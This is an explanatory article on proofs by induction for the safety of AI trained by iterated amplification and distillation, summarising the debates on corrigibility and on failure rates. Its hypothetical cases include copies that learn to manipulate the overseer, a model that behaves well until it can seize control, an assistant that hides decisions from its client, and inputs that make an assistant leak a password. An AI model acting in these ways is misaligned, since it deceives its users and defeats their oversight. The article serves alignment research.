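# Inductive arguments for the safety of AI systems trained by amplification and distillation

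## The scheme and its proof by induction

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification, is a proposed method of training AI systems to do work that people can neither do nor check on their own. The computer scientist Paul Christiano developed it as an approach to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its user wants, and published the main paper on it while working at OpenAI. In each round of training, a person works with many copies of the current AI model, forming a team that is slower than the model but more capable. Engineers then train a new, fast model to reproduce the team's output, and this model replaces the old one in the next round.

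The argument that the result will be safe has the form of a proof by induction. Mathematicians use induction to prove that a statement holds for every whole number by proving it for the first number, then proving that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Here the first model corresponds to the first number. If that model is safe and each round preserves safety, then the fiftieth model is safe too, even in work that no person could inspect. The dispute is over whether each round preserves safety.

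### Why train a system this way

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a machine-learning system can get its training signal, the measure of performance it learns from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. Neither method works for economic policy or the security of a large computer network, because one person cannot take in enough to judge what the system is doing, and waiting years to see how the economy fared is too slow for training. Developers then tend to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with what they want. But a system that maximises its users' reported satisfaction may learn to deceive them into giving high ratings.

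Cotra's summary of Christiano's proposal, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), describes the same problem as a trade-off. If developers reward a model for eventual results, it can discover strategies that no human would have thought of, some of which no human would want. If they train it to imitate an expert, it stays within the range of known human behaviour and is less dangerous, but it gets no better than the expert. Iterated amplification is meant to exceed human ability using only the second, narrow kind of training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still describes the method in much the same way, as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones.

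### Two rounds with a personal assistant

Cotra's running example is a personal assistant. A human expert, H, first trains a model, A[0], to imitate how H does the job, which includes reading instructions, writing emails and putting together a schedule. Cotra assumes that A[0] is nearly as good as H, which would have required a much stronger form of imitation learning than existed in 2018. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it is much faster, and H can run many copies at once.

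Amplification uses both advantages. To handle a client's requests, H asks one copy of A[0] to find a time for the recurring team meeting, another to handle the lunch order, and a third to handle the household budget, then combines the results. The team of H and the copies is written Amplify(H, A[0]). It makes better decisions than H or A[0] alone, but takes far more time and computation. In Christiano's illustration, H has an hour to think and calls the assistant thousands of times, which is impractical for answering a client's email.

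Hence distillation. Engineers train a fast model, A[1], to give directly the answers that the team reaches slowly. They can do this by imitation, or by having the team score the new model's attempts and rewarding it for high scores. In the second round H works with copies of A[1], each of which can now do roughly what the whole first team did, so H can hand out larger pieces of work: one copy might reorganise a month of travel, where a copy of A[0] could only find a free hour. The second team trains A[2]. In general,

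A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])).

Suppose, as an idealisation, that distillation copies perfectly and that H always asks ten subquestions. Then A[0] answers as one person would, A[1] as 11 people would, A[2] as 111 and A[6] as 1,111,111. With k subquestions, A[n] stands in for 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ copies of H. Christiano named the limit of this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It consists of a person who can ask questions of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. He proposed it as the most precise statement he had of a person's considered judgement, though one with plenty of problems. Nobody could run HCH, but it serves as the ideal that the trained models approximate.

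AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, uses a similar loop. A neural network proposes moves, a computationally intensive search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network is trained to predict the outcome of the search. The search is the amplification and the training is the distillation. But Go's rules determine who wins, whereas Christiano and colleagues stress that iterated amplification has no outside objective, and that what counts as a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the replies. Their experiments used small algorithmic puzzles, with a program in place of H. The difference from Go matters for the safety argument because a Go program that drifts into bad play starts to lose, while there is no such check on an assistant that drifts.

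### The proof

Let S stand for the safety property. The proof has three parts.

1. Base case: A[0] has S.
2. Amplification step: if A[n] has S, then Amplify(H, A[n]) has S.
3. Distillation step: if Amplify(H, A[n]) has S, then A[n+1] has S.

The assumption that A[n] has S is the inductive hypothesis. Given all three parts, S holds for A[1], then for A[2], and so on. The base case looks the easiest, since A[0] is no more able than H and H can check its work. The induction can also start from a model that answers at random, as in the 2018 paper. H then gets nothing useful from the copies and answers the simple questions alone, so the first team is effectively just H.

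Two candidates for S recur in the literature, benignness and corrigibility. Christiano calls an agent benign if it is not trying to act against its user's wishes. An assistant that books the wrong hotel out of incompetence is therefore still benign, but one that hides a booking from the client to serve some end of its own is not. A corrigible agent cooperates with its user's control by being honest and helpful and staying open to correction. An agent can be benign without being corrigible. Christiano's example is an AI system that pursues a person's long-term values so single-mindedly that it takes power away from that person in the short term, for safety or speed. Stuart Armstrong has questioned whether any property of this sort keeps its meaning as an agent's ability grows.

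The early versions of the argument date from 2017. In January, Christiano (2017) presented slides on an implementation called ALBA, in which an expert first trains a weak agent. The function meant to return the finished system is named "hopefully_aligned_agent". Two months later he set out the general strategy, whose first claim was that every agent in the sequence is benign. He called this "plausible by induction". If the overseer (the person or team whose judgements train the model) is benign, and reward learning and robustness work, then the trained agent is benign. If the agent is benign, and amplification works, then the amplified team is benign.

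The argument depends mostly on its conditions. "Robustness works" means that the trained agent stays benign on inputs unlike any it met in training, which is close to what the distillation step has to prove. "Amplification works" means that the team acquires no new preferences as it becomes more capable, which is what the amplification step has to prove. So the 2017 argument is best read as splitting the vague problem of how to make a powerful system safe into two problems that people can study separately, without solving either.

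Christiano wrote that nobody had formalised the claim and that a complete formalisation might be impossible. He also noted that an agent may be benign only with high probability. The probability of error may then increase exponentially as the induction proceeds, in which case the amplification step would have to do more than in the version above. He thought the basic strategy had a chance, perhaps as high as 50%, of eventually producing benign, state-of-the-art agents of the kind he had in mind, and he named robustness as the largest technical uncertainty.

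An outside assessment, *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, gives a reason to doubt that a formal proof is near. Analysing amplification requires modelling H as an agent with limited computing power, and no existing model of agents implied that a scheme like HCH would work. A theorem would need a mathematical description of a person dividing up a problem sensibly. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano invited arguments that the approach would meet obstacles it could not overcome, and said that he did not yet have a solution to defend.

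He later added the condition that distillation preserves safety only if the overseer is smart enough relative to the model in training, so amplification has to produce overseers that are smart enough. The induction hypothesis for each round then becomes that the team has S and is capable enough to supervise its successor. If a round preserves S but leaves the team without enough capability, the induction still fails at the next distillation.

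Making training efficient creates another difficulty for the proof, which assumes a series of separate models, A[0], A[1], A[2] and so on, each trained by a team that uses the previous one. Training a long series takes a lot of compute, so Christiano expected practical versions to collapse it into a single model that helps to produce its own training signal, and the 2018 paper trains one continuously updated model in this way. This removes the order that the induction depends on. Christiano pointed to a bad equilibrium in which the model manipulates the team's judgements and the manipulated judgements reward manipulation. He suggested having H sometimes decide without the model, or letting H consult an older copy of it, both of which restore part of the original sequence.

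### What the steps assume

Cotra lists three properties that seem necessary, though probably not sufficient, for the scheme to work. First, distillation must produce a fast agent that behaves as its overseer would have, without introducing misaligned optimisation or dropping important parts of what the overseer values. Second, amplification must call an aligned agent many times without introducing misaligned optimisation. Third, at least some human experts must be able to keep amplifying without limit. Cotra describes this last property as a threshold above which a person with unlimited time and memory, and assistants of similar intelligence to delegate to, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve.

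The third property concerns capability, and a safety proof doesn't need it. Without it, though, the proof would apply to a system that stops improving, and developers who wanted a more capable one would train something else. Christiano's 2017 argument includes a corresponding second claim, that the final agent performs as well as the best agent ordinary training can produce. This requires that, for each level of ability below the maximum, amplification can raise some agent above that level.

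Cotra argues only tentatively for the two safety properties. Each copy of A[0] makes each decision as a human assistant would, so "we can hope" that the team preserves alignment. A[1] then learns from an aligned team by narrow methods that add no new behaviour, so we can hope that it is aligned too. Some later accounts are more confident. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), alignment is ensured because every capability and behaviour of the stronger system originates in human supervision. The induction does not support so strong a conclusion, because a model can learn all it knows from supervised examples and still do something its supervisors never intended when an input is unlike any of those examples.

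The inductive form does not depend on imitation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which the user first trains an agent A₁ by giving feedback on its results. Each agent Aₖ₋₁ then helps the user evaluate the results of Aₖ. For example, to help the user judge a fantasy novel written by Aₖ, Aₖ₋₁ summarises the plot, checks the grammar and assesses the flow of the prose. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still groups recursive reward modelling with iterated amplification as a way of breaking evaluation into parts that people can supervise.

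Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They grant that the second assumption fails for plain yes-or-no questions, where there is only the answer to judge, but say that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. The evaluation must cover every aspect of the task, since the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Their conclusion is conditional in the same way as Christiano's. If the accumulated error is bounded and reward modelling yields aligned agents, one can argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned. They leave open whether a small mistake by one agent leads to a larger one in the next.

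### How strong a guarantee

"A[n] is safe" can mean at least three things. Under an average-case guarantee, the model fails with probability at most ε on an input drawn from a stated distribution D. Under a high-probability guarantee, for each input, the model fails with probability at most δ, where the chance lies in the model's own random choices. Under a worst-case guarantee, there is no input on which the model fails badly. Each guarantee implies the one before it, but not the reverse. For example, a model with an average failure rate of one in a million may fail every time on one particular input, if that input is rare enough in D.

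A proof by induction has to establish a guarantee of the same strength at every step, because the conclusion of one round is the premise of the next. Leike and colleagues observe that there are emails a personal assistant should never write, such as one that sends the client's bank password to a stranger. Suppose someone has proved the amplification step in worst-case form: if no message can make A[n] send the password, then no message can make the team send it. Engineers then distil the team into A[n+1], test it on a million messages from the client's ordinary mail, and establish that it errs on fewer than one in a hundred thousand. This average-case result does not rule out a wording that makes A[n+1] send the password, and a fraudster who finds one can use it every day. The next amplification step needs the premise that no such wording exists. Nobody has shown that, so the induction fails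 after one round even though the theorem and the test result are both correct.

One repair is to raise distillation to the worst-case standard, but ordinary testing cannot do this because there are always messages that nobody has tried. The other is to lower the whole proof to the average case, which makes it hard to choose the training distribution D. The team receives the client's mail, but the copies of A[n+1] inside the team receive H's subquestions, such as whether a given sender is really the client's bank. A model can be reliable on the first kind of input and poor on the second. Christiano and colleagues therefore require D to cover every subquestion that comes up during amplification as well as the questions of real interest. They leave it to the designer to construct such a distribution, and to do so again in each round, because H will ask a better assistant different questions.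 Even if all of this succeeds, the proof establishes only average-case reliability, which is good enough for lunch orders but could still let an attacker who searches for the right message obtain the password.

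## Conceptual arguments: which safety property survives a step

For the induction to work, the safety property S has to mean the same thing in every round, even though the assistant in round fifty is far more capable than the first one and does different work. In 2017 and 2018, Christiano and several critics debated mainly whether benignness or corrigibility meets this condition, mostly in blog posts and comments. Nobody proved a theorem or ran an experiment. Their arguments show what a proof would have to contain, but not whether one exists.

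### Safety that depends on power

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) that "preserving alignment" is not a valid concept, because nearly every agent is aligned only under certain conditions. One of his examples is a spam filter, which is aligned with its user as long as it cannot influence the sending or receiving of messages. If it gained that power, it could pursue the same aim of keeping the inbox free of spam by stopping everyone from writing to the user.

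Armstrong writes T[n] for the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] for the set of policies it can choose among, which stands in for its power. He accepts that some process can probably preserve alignment in the following sense:

If A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] is aligned on T[n] using P[n].

But developers build A[n+1] to do more than A[n] could, so the proof needs a different conclusion:

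A[n+1] is aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1].

In the personal assistant example, A[0] finds a free hour and A[1] reorganises a month of travel. Showing that A[1] still finds free hours honestly gives us little evidence about whether it would cancel a hospital appointment to make the itinerary cheaper.

One repair is to require from the start that the agent be aligned on every task and with every policy. Armstrong answers that only a hypothetical, perfectly friendly AI would meet this requirement. Even people don't, since others can get them to act against their own interests in many circumstances. This stronger property would carry over from round to round, but nobody could establish it for A[0].

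He also thinks it doesn't help that each copy handles only a small piece of the work, because whether a small action is acceptable often depends on the whole situation. An agent ordered to drive someone to an important meeting may have to decide whether it can run over a pigeon on the way, and the answer is different if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every copy the full context defeats the purpose of delegating, and writing complete instructions that cover all the trade-offs a copy might meet is as hard as specifying human values.

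A reader of a later post by Armstrong described a case in which no single round goes wrong. An agent is indifferent to how much energy it uses. Its consumption starts at one watt and rises tenfold with each round. This is harmless for the first several rounds, but after ten rounds the agent uses ten gigawatts because of a flaw it had from the start.

### A property that covers successors

In September 2018 Armstrong reported on a discussion with Christiano, who had confirmed that he meant something stronger by alignment. On this reading, an aligned agent takes no unaligned actions, and it also assesses more capable agents in a way that preserves alignment, including their own ability to preserve it, and so on. Call this property S*. In a simplified picture where A[n] checks A[n+1], its definition refers to itself:

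An agent has S* if it takes no unaligned actions and every successor it approves has S*.

Armstrong agreed that this property "does induct properly". The inductive step follows almost from the definition, since any successor that A[n] approves has S* if A[n] does. The base case, which looked like the easiest part of the proof, becomes the hardest. H can check whether A[0] books the right hotel, but to establish S*, H has to know that A[0] would judge A[1] correctly, that A[1] would judge A[2] correctly, and so on through agents that nobody has built.

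Armstrong expected one of four outcomes for any property C that someone might propose, and thought the first three more likely:

1. C does not carry over from one round to the next.
2. C already contains a full account of what people value, so the induction works but achieves nothing.
3. C carries over but is too narrow to make the final system safe.
4. C carries over and the result is safe, but only one or two rounds are necessary.

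When asked about the fourth, he described building a few levels of more capable agents, under tight constraints, to solve specific problems blocking a safe design. He had suggested something similar in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, which was to stop at about A[10] and use it to work out human preferences. He added that proponents did not present the scheme this way.

He offered the list as intuition, and one reply under the post gives a good reason to doubt that it covers the likely cases. If each A[n] maximises a simple utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, then the first three outcomes on the list do seem to be the only possibilities. But an early agent could instead want to help people, know that it does not know how best to do so, and therefore ask them and defer to them. It might go through many rounds before it learned what people value, and the induction would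 matter throughout those rounds. Another reply pointed to a trade-off in step size. If A[n+1] is much more capable than A[n], then A[n] cannot assess it well, while smaller steps mean more rounds in which something can fail.

Löb's theorem is also an obstacle to a strict version of S*, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove in a formal system, and wants to build a successor that uses the same system. To approve the successor in general terms, the agent must prove that whatever the system proves to be safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. The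 obstacle affects agents that demand formal proof of their successors' safety, whereas H and the copies in amplification rely on judgement and testing. A mathematician who proved the induction would do so from outside the sequence.

### Why Christiano chose corrigibility

The agent in that reply, which defers because it knows its own ignorance, resembles the one Christiano described a year earlier in *Corrigibility* (2017). He wrote there that his earlier arguments should have used corrigibility instead of benignness. He reasoned that an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its own preferences, so if it has learned a distorted version of what its user wants, its successors will have the same distortion or a worse one. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the user's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the user would want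 the approximation to improve. A roughly corrigible agent will therefore help to correct its own errors.

Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that many starting points lead towards the same acceptable result. He compares the sequence of agents to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. The inductive step therefore has to show only that no round pushes the system out of the basin, not that A[n+1] has exactly the values of A[n]. In any given round the system either leaves the basin or doesn't, so one can sensibly ask how probable leaving is.

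He also argues that corrigibility is easy to learn. The agent he has in mind acts on its user's short-term preferences. It turns off when the user presses the off button because the user wants it to at that moment. An agent can predict this, and that people object to being misled, without a detailed theory of human values. He thinks it is easier to judge whether a described plan would deceive someone than to invent the deception, and that more capable agents should get better at such predictions. By contrast, an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals has a reason to resist if its idea of those goals differs slightly from the user's, because the two become adversaries.

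Christiano described the argument as "not at all formal". He granted that some small changes to an agent would push it out of the basin, and that an agent that has learned to be corrigible can still fail on unfamiliar inputs. The basin therefore helps with gradual drift across rounds but does not solve the worst-case problem in distillation. He gave about a 50% chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance and use in analysis. A year later, in *Prize for probable problems*, he listed obstacles that might defeat the whole approach, including the possibility that corrigibility is incoherent, too hard to learn, or lost in amplification.

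Nayebi has since formalized corrigibility in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, using the off-switch game, a model of an AI system whose human supervisor may want to shut it down. The agent's utility function has five components: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and a bounded reward for the task. They are weighted so that a gain on a lower component can never outweigh a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of the game and gives guarantees for settings with many steps and incomplete information. At least one version of corrigibility is therefore precise enough to prove theorems about. Using it in the induction would still require showing that distillation produces a model with these components in this order, even though the training signal specifies only the team's answers.

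### Corrigible to whom

The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out to Armstrong that his first critique had missed the role of corrigibility. Dai thought corrigibility might be easier to learn than values and more tolerant of error, but warned that this could be an illusion. Armstrong replied in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) with the example of a valet whose ageing billionaire employer wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The employer won't have time to look through every album, so the valet can influence the will by putting flattering photographs of one grandnephew on top. A good valet would ask what criteria the employer wants to use and pick a representative selection.

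Suppose a billionaire is going senile and wants his valet to help him decide as he would have in his prime, which he remembers as better than it was. The valet could serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he remembers being. Or suppose the billionaire wants to learn what makes a good charity. Any explanation will shape what he comes to value, and many explanations fit the vague values he has now. Armstrong concludes that a powerful agent making long-term decisions cannot be corrigible without working out what people truly value, and that once it has done so, corrigibility adds little. A list of forbidden methods cannot replace that work if an AI system can convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. He does think weaker forms of corrigibility are useful in building safe systems.

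Christiano's proposed test was to ask the system what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. If it said that it wanted him to believe X, he would tell it not to influence him in ways he doesn't endorse, and it would stop. If it lied, further questions would expose the inconsistency unless it kept up an elaborate set of lies. He expected a sharp line between the two kinds of system, which would make a workable definition. Armstrong objected that a manipulative valet could truthfully say that it was helping its employer write his will. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought the disagreement came from looking at outcomes when the concept is about motives. An AI adviser that steers the billionaire towards charities' administrative costs because that makes its own work easier is not corrigible, while one that mentions them because he is known to be frugal is corrigible. Shah acknowledged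 that there was no good definition of an AI system's motives and no good test for them.

Dai's own example is harder to answer because nobody in it has a bad motive. An honest system believes, from its best understanding of moral philosophy, that its user should value X, and it offers to go through the arguments on both sides. But its understanding is biased, and its clear presentation is very persuasive. The user asks many questions, gets honest answers, and ends up with a mistaken value. Dai then asked which user the system should be corrigible to. If it is the original user, there is no basin of attraction, since nothing pushes the system back towards the original belief. If it is the current user, the basin exists, but the system can move it.

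Christiano chose the current user. He wanted a system that changes people's values only in the ways they want, and did not expect it to prevent all moral error. He agreed with Dai that protecting against value drift is a separate problem, but considered it less urgent. This matters for the induction because H is part of the team in every round and consults increasingly persuasive assistants. Each step could preserve corrigibility towards the current H while the H of round fifty approves what the H of round one would have rejected. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong compares the late-stage H to a king who depends on his ministers' summaries. Even if the ministers don't conspire, if they all share one bias and can influence the king, he will endorse choices that they have in effect made for him.

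### Whether deference lasts

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that training can produce lasting deference. He accepts that corrigibility is probably simpler than the whole of human values, but thinks it conflicts with almost any effective way of reasoning. He compares a corrigible system to a superintelligence that is normal except that it believes 51 is prime. Such a mind is possible in principle, but a model that learned from examples of how people would behave if 51 were prime would be unlikely to keep the belief once it could examine and improve its own reasoning. He also sees no reason to think that a chain of deferential agents, each slightly smarter than the last, will produce a highly intelligent system that defers if nobody knows how to build one.

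*“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents MIRI's position, which is much the same. It argues that an AI system has a reason to avoid shutdown because shutdown makes it less likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. Christiano argued in 2017 that this reasoning applies to agents with fixed goals about the world, and that an agent acting on its user's present wishes has no such reason when the user wants to turn it off. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which kind of agent training will produce.

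Christiano's plan assumes that each round of training can make the model behave corrigibly on all inputs, not that an agent which learned to be corrigible in one situation will stay so in a new one. The open question is how much larger the model has to be as a result. Christiano thought there was more than one chance in three that alignment methods would keep working as AI systems grew, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that they would not.

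Another participant suggested that there is a broad basin of agents that seem corrigible until they see a chance to seize control, but no broad basin of agents that are actually corrigible. Christiano replied that an agent waiting for its chance was never in the basin of corrigibility. The basin argument rules out a system arriving at such behaviour through many tiny losses of corrigibility. It does not settle whether training can exclude a model that behaves well for as long as it has to, which is again the worst-case question.

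### Safe members, unsafe group

A team may not be corrigible even if every member is. This was the main objection in a set by Yudkowsky that MIRI published in 2018, with Christiano's replies interspersed. Yudkowsky adapted John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who speaks only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for handling Chinese symbols. In Yudkowsky's view, the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. But then the person's own preferences, such as which dish to order, have no influence on what the room writes.

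Christiano had once described an amplified team to Yudkowsky as people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky imagined that each person arrives knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, yet the team uses Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. However good these people are, they cannot tell whether the team is using the method for good or ill, because none of them understands it.

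Christiano did not dispute this. He said that his argument had never been that a system of aligned parts is aligned. In his view misalignment has specific causes, namely processes within a system that optimise for something its users don't want. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add capability without creating one, and repeat. This adds a premise to the amplification step:

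If A[n] has S, and the way H combines the copies creates no harmful optimisation, then Amplify(H, A[n]) has S.

The inductive hypothesis is about A[n], so it doesn't support the new premise, which is about H's method. Christiano named two ways the premise could fail.

One is selection within the group, where ideas and habits that spread well among the members will become common whether or not they serve the user. In Armstrong's version, which works through distillation, H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan, each with a different random seed, and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Engineers distil this process, so A[n+1] learns whatever wins H's approval fastest. Armstrong expects that after a few more rounds the agents will be extremely good at manipulating H, although nobody wanted this. If H starts looking for corrupted copies, the process will favour those that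 look uncorrupted. The pressure can also come from H, who in a middle round might distrust the people in charge of later rounds and, with the best intentions, use the copies to influence them. Engineers would then distil a skilled manipulator.

Christiano thought that the methods he had proposed for making a team more reliable and harder to attack would probably control this kind of selection, but said that the tools to analyse it were missing. Armstrong agreed that his own examples would be easy to patch, but worried that patching every hole one can find does not show that none are left.

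The other failure comes from ordinary subquestions. In Christiano's example, H first asks a copy, "What does the user want?", and receives some representation of the user's values. H then asks another copy which behaviour is best according to those values. Suppose the user is the personal assistant's client, who wants help planning her month. The first copy returns a reasonable list of savings, health, progress at work, and time with her family, but omits that she likes to make career decisions herself. The second copy looks for the plan that scores highest on the list and finds one that declines a job interview on her behalf without telling her, because she might object and the score would fall.

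Although neither copy has lied or disobeyed, together they form an agent that maximises an estimate of the client's values, errors included. Christiano chose corrigibility to avoid this kind of agent. H could solve this case by asking instead which decisions the client would want to make herself, but the same pattern can appear at any level where a copy divides up a question. Eric Langlois, a winner of the competition in *Prize for probable problems*, remarked how tempting it is to ask what an action's outcome would be, then how good that outcome is, and repeat. Christiano concluded that common sense is not enough for H, who has to know which forms of optimisation cause trouble. He expected to need theoretical progress on that question before the scheme could work.

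In the comment that won him 3,000 dollars, Langlois argued that a group of safe agents can still be unsafe. He was discussing meta-execution, the form of amplification in which each agent sees only a small piece of the input. He argued that a group of this kind that is useful for general questions can probably carry out any computation. A suitable input could then make the group run an attacker's program while each agent handles a harmless fragment. He compared this to a known hacking technique in which the attacker adds no code and only chains together pieces of an existing program. William Saunders added that agents who see so little are also less able to notice such an attack.

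Small pieces have another drawback. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), which won the largest prize, Dai argued that an overseer restricted to small pieces for safety becomes overly literal. It lacks a common-sense grasp of language and cannot judge for itself what users want or need. These abilities make up much of corrigibility, so the model cannot learn corrigibility from such an overseer. The system could later try to learn from people outside, but large pieces might corrupt them, and small pieces would leave out what the system needs to know.

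### Copies that are not exact

Yudkowsky's other main objection in the MIRI exchange concerns distillation. He thought the most promising idea in the scheme was exact imitation, because an exact copy of a good person has that person's good qualities and nothing else. Developers cannot guarantee this with ordinary training. For example, if they reward a system for writing a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, they can test whether the program solves them, but they cannot easily test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals.

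Exact imitation may be harder than superhuman performance. Yudkowsky argued that it is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. A system able to imitate a person perfectly would have to be more capable than the person, so developers would need a trustworthy superintelligence before they could begin. If they settle for less exact copies, safety depends on how the copies differ from the person. A model that behaves like a slightly less clever version of the person is probably safe, but one that merely passes for the person under human inspection might be doing anything that humans cannot detect.

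Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said he relied instead on a more capable overseer with insight into the model's reasoning, and on training methods aimed at the worst case. He said that if either proved impossible, he would largely give up on the approach. In Cotra's account, the main reason for hope about the distillation step was instead the narrowness of the training. Christiano called Yudkowsky's objections legitimate, but thought that other approaches to alignment faced most of the same difficulties.

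### One model in both roles

These arguments all assume a sequence of separate agents. If developers train a single model A instead, they risk the bad equilibrium in which manipulation earns reward. Suppose A drafts a budget for the client, and H asks another copy of A whether the draft is sound. If the copy gives a misleadingly favourable summary, the draft earns a high reward. That reward reinforces whatever produced the draft, in the same model that wrote the misleading summary.

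A model can get stuck in manipulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manipulative draft gains 1 point of reward if the advising copy covers for it, which happens with probability m, and loses 3 if the advising copy exposes it. The average gain is m − 3(1 − m), which is positive only when m is above 3/4. Training therefore makes a mostly honest model more honest, but drives a model with m above 3/4 towards manipulating every time. Both end states are stable, and rewards may be high throughout in the second.

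Suppose that, as Christiano suggested, H judges without A in a fraction q of cases, and always detects manipulation in those cases. Then even a model that always manipulates gains only (1 − q) − 3q on average. This is negative when q is more than 1/4, which removes the bad equilibrium in this example. But the calculation assumes that H can detect manipulation without A's help, which is realistic for a lunch order and much less so for the work that amplification is meant to make possible.

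His other remedy, consulting an older copy of A, gives H more help. But it works only if the older copy is honest, which is again the inductive hypothesis, applied to successive versions of one model. A further advantage of separate agents is that developers can make sure ability rises gradually from one to the next. Christiano saw no straightforward way to do the same with a single model.

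## Probability models: random failures and inputs that always cause failure

The proof treats each round as either preserving S or losing it. In practice a model fails some of the time, and amplification gives it many chances to fail. Suppose H divides a job among ten copies of A[n], each copy fails 1% of the time, the failures are independent, and any one failure spoils the result. The team succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, so it fails 9.6% of the time. If distillation copies the team perfectly, A[n+1] also fails 9.6% of the time, and a team of ten such copies fails 63% of the time.

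If a copy fails by chance, H can ask several copies the same question and compare their answers, since another copy will probably answer well. This doesn't help when the question itself causes the failure, because every copy will fail on it. Christiano proposed reliability amplification for chance failures and security amplification for inputs that cause failure.

### How failures accumulate

A more reliable starting model only delays the problem. An error rate of one in a billion grows about tenfold in each round of ten calls and is above one half after nine rounds. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, worked out a more general case, in which combining the answers can also go wrong. Let p be the probability that a single solver is right, b the number of subproblems at each level, and ρ the probability of combining correct answers correctly. After d levels of delegation, the final answer is right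 with probability

ρ^((b^d − 1)/(b − 1)) × p^(b^d).

The exponent b^d grows exponentially with depth, so reliability falls very fast. With three subproblems per level, p = 55% and ρ = 90%, the answer is right 15% of the time after one level, 0.3% after two, and less than one time in ten million after three.

These figures assume that nobody notices a mistake. A person combining ten answers about a client's travel will often catch a hotel booking for the wrong month, so for ordinary errors b should count only the calls whose failures H would miss. Christiano was concerned with a worse failure, in which a copy stops cooperating and tries to do damage. For that case, it is safer to assume that one such copy is enough to make the whole system fail.

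The inductive argument as a whole also depends on the probability that S survives every round. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving S, the chance that S survives 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of surviving them all, the risk in each round would have to be about one in 100,000. This calculation assumes that rounds fail independently. If the main danger is a mistake common to all rounds, such as H misunderstanding corrigibility, the total risk could be much closer to the risk of a single round. Reliability amplification deals only with failures of individual copies, because voting among copies cannot repair a round in which the whole team has lost S.

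### Reliability amplification

Christiano's 2016 proposal starts from a probability distribution over policies, where a policy is a complete rule for responding to inputs. He calls the distribution ε-close to benign if its total variation distance from some distribution over benign policies is at most ε, meaning that the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two. For example, an agent that follows a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and a hostile one with probability ε is ε-close to benign. The goal is to combine copies of such an agent into a system of similar ability that is much closer to benign.

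A benign policy in this sense behaves well on every input, so whether a copy fails depends on which policy it happens to follow, not on the input. In Christiano's example, he himself might feel an irresistible urge to cause a catastrophe on one day in a million, and he wanted a group of copies that would act on such an urge only once in a billion days.

His method uses three copies, which discuss the problem and each propose an action. Each copy can then approve any number of the proposals, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If all three copies are benign, so is the result. The probability that two or more are hostile is about 3ε², which is 3 in 10,000 when ε is 1%.

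That leaves the case of exactly one hostile copy, which has probability about 3ε. Choosing a proposal at random would pick the hostile one a third of the time, giving a total failure probability of ε, the same as for a single copy. Any improvement must therefore come from the two benign copies recognising which proposals are good. If they always can, the failure probability drops from ε to O(ε²), meaning at most a constant times ε².

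If instead they let the hostile proposal win with probability q, this case contributes an error of 3qε. That is still an improvement when q is below 1/3, but the error falls only by a constant factor. Christiano expected something like this in general and hoped the factor would be very good. He added the vote to ALBA's code, just before the step in which copies call one another, and moved the problem from the list of things that "will fail" to the list of those that need improvement.

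Whether a vote is needed depends partly on how engineers distil. A model that imitates a team will copy its failures at the same rate. Suppose instead that the team scores the model's actions and misjudges 1% of them at random. A harmful action then scores about 0.01 on average and a good one about 0.99, so a model that maximises its score still avoids the harmful one. Christiano regarded this as a form of reliability amplification that reward training provides without a separate step, but only if the training finds the best action accurately enough.

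Voting also costs capability, because copies that are criticising one another's proposals have less time for the task. Christiano described the trade-off with four quantities. A reliability step divides the error rate by R and lowers capability by Δ. A capability step, meaning ordinary amplification, multiplies the error rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. Developers can mix the two kinds of step in any proportion. Some mixture improves both reliability and capability if

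Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

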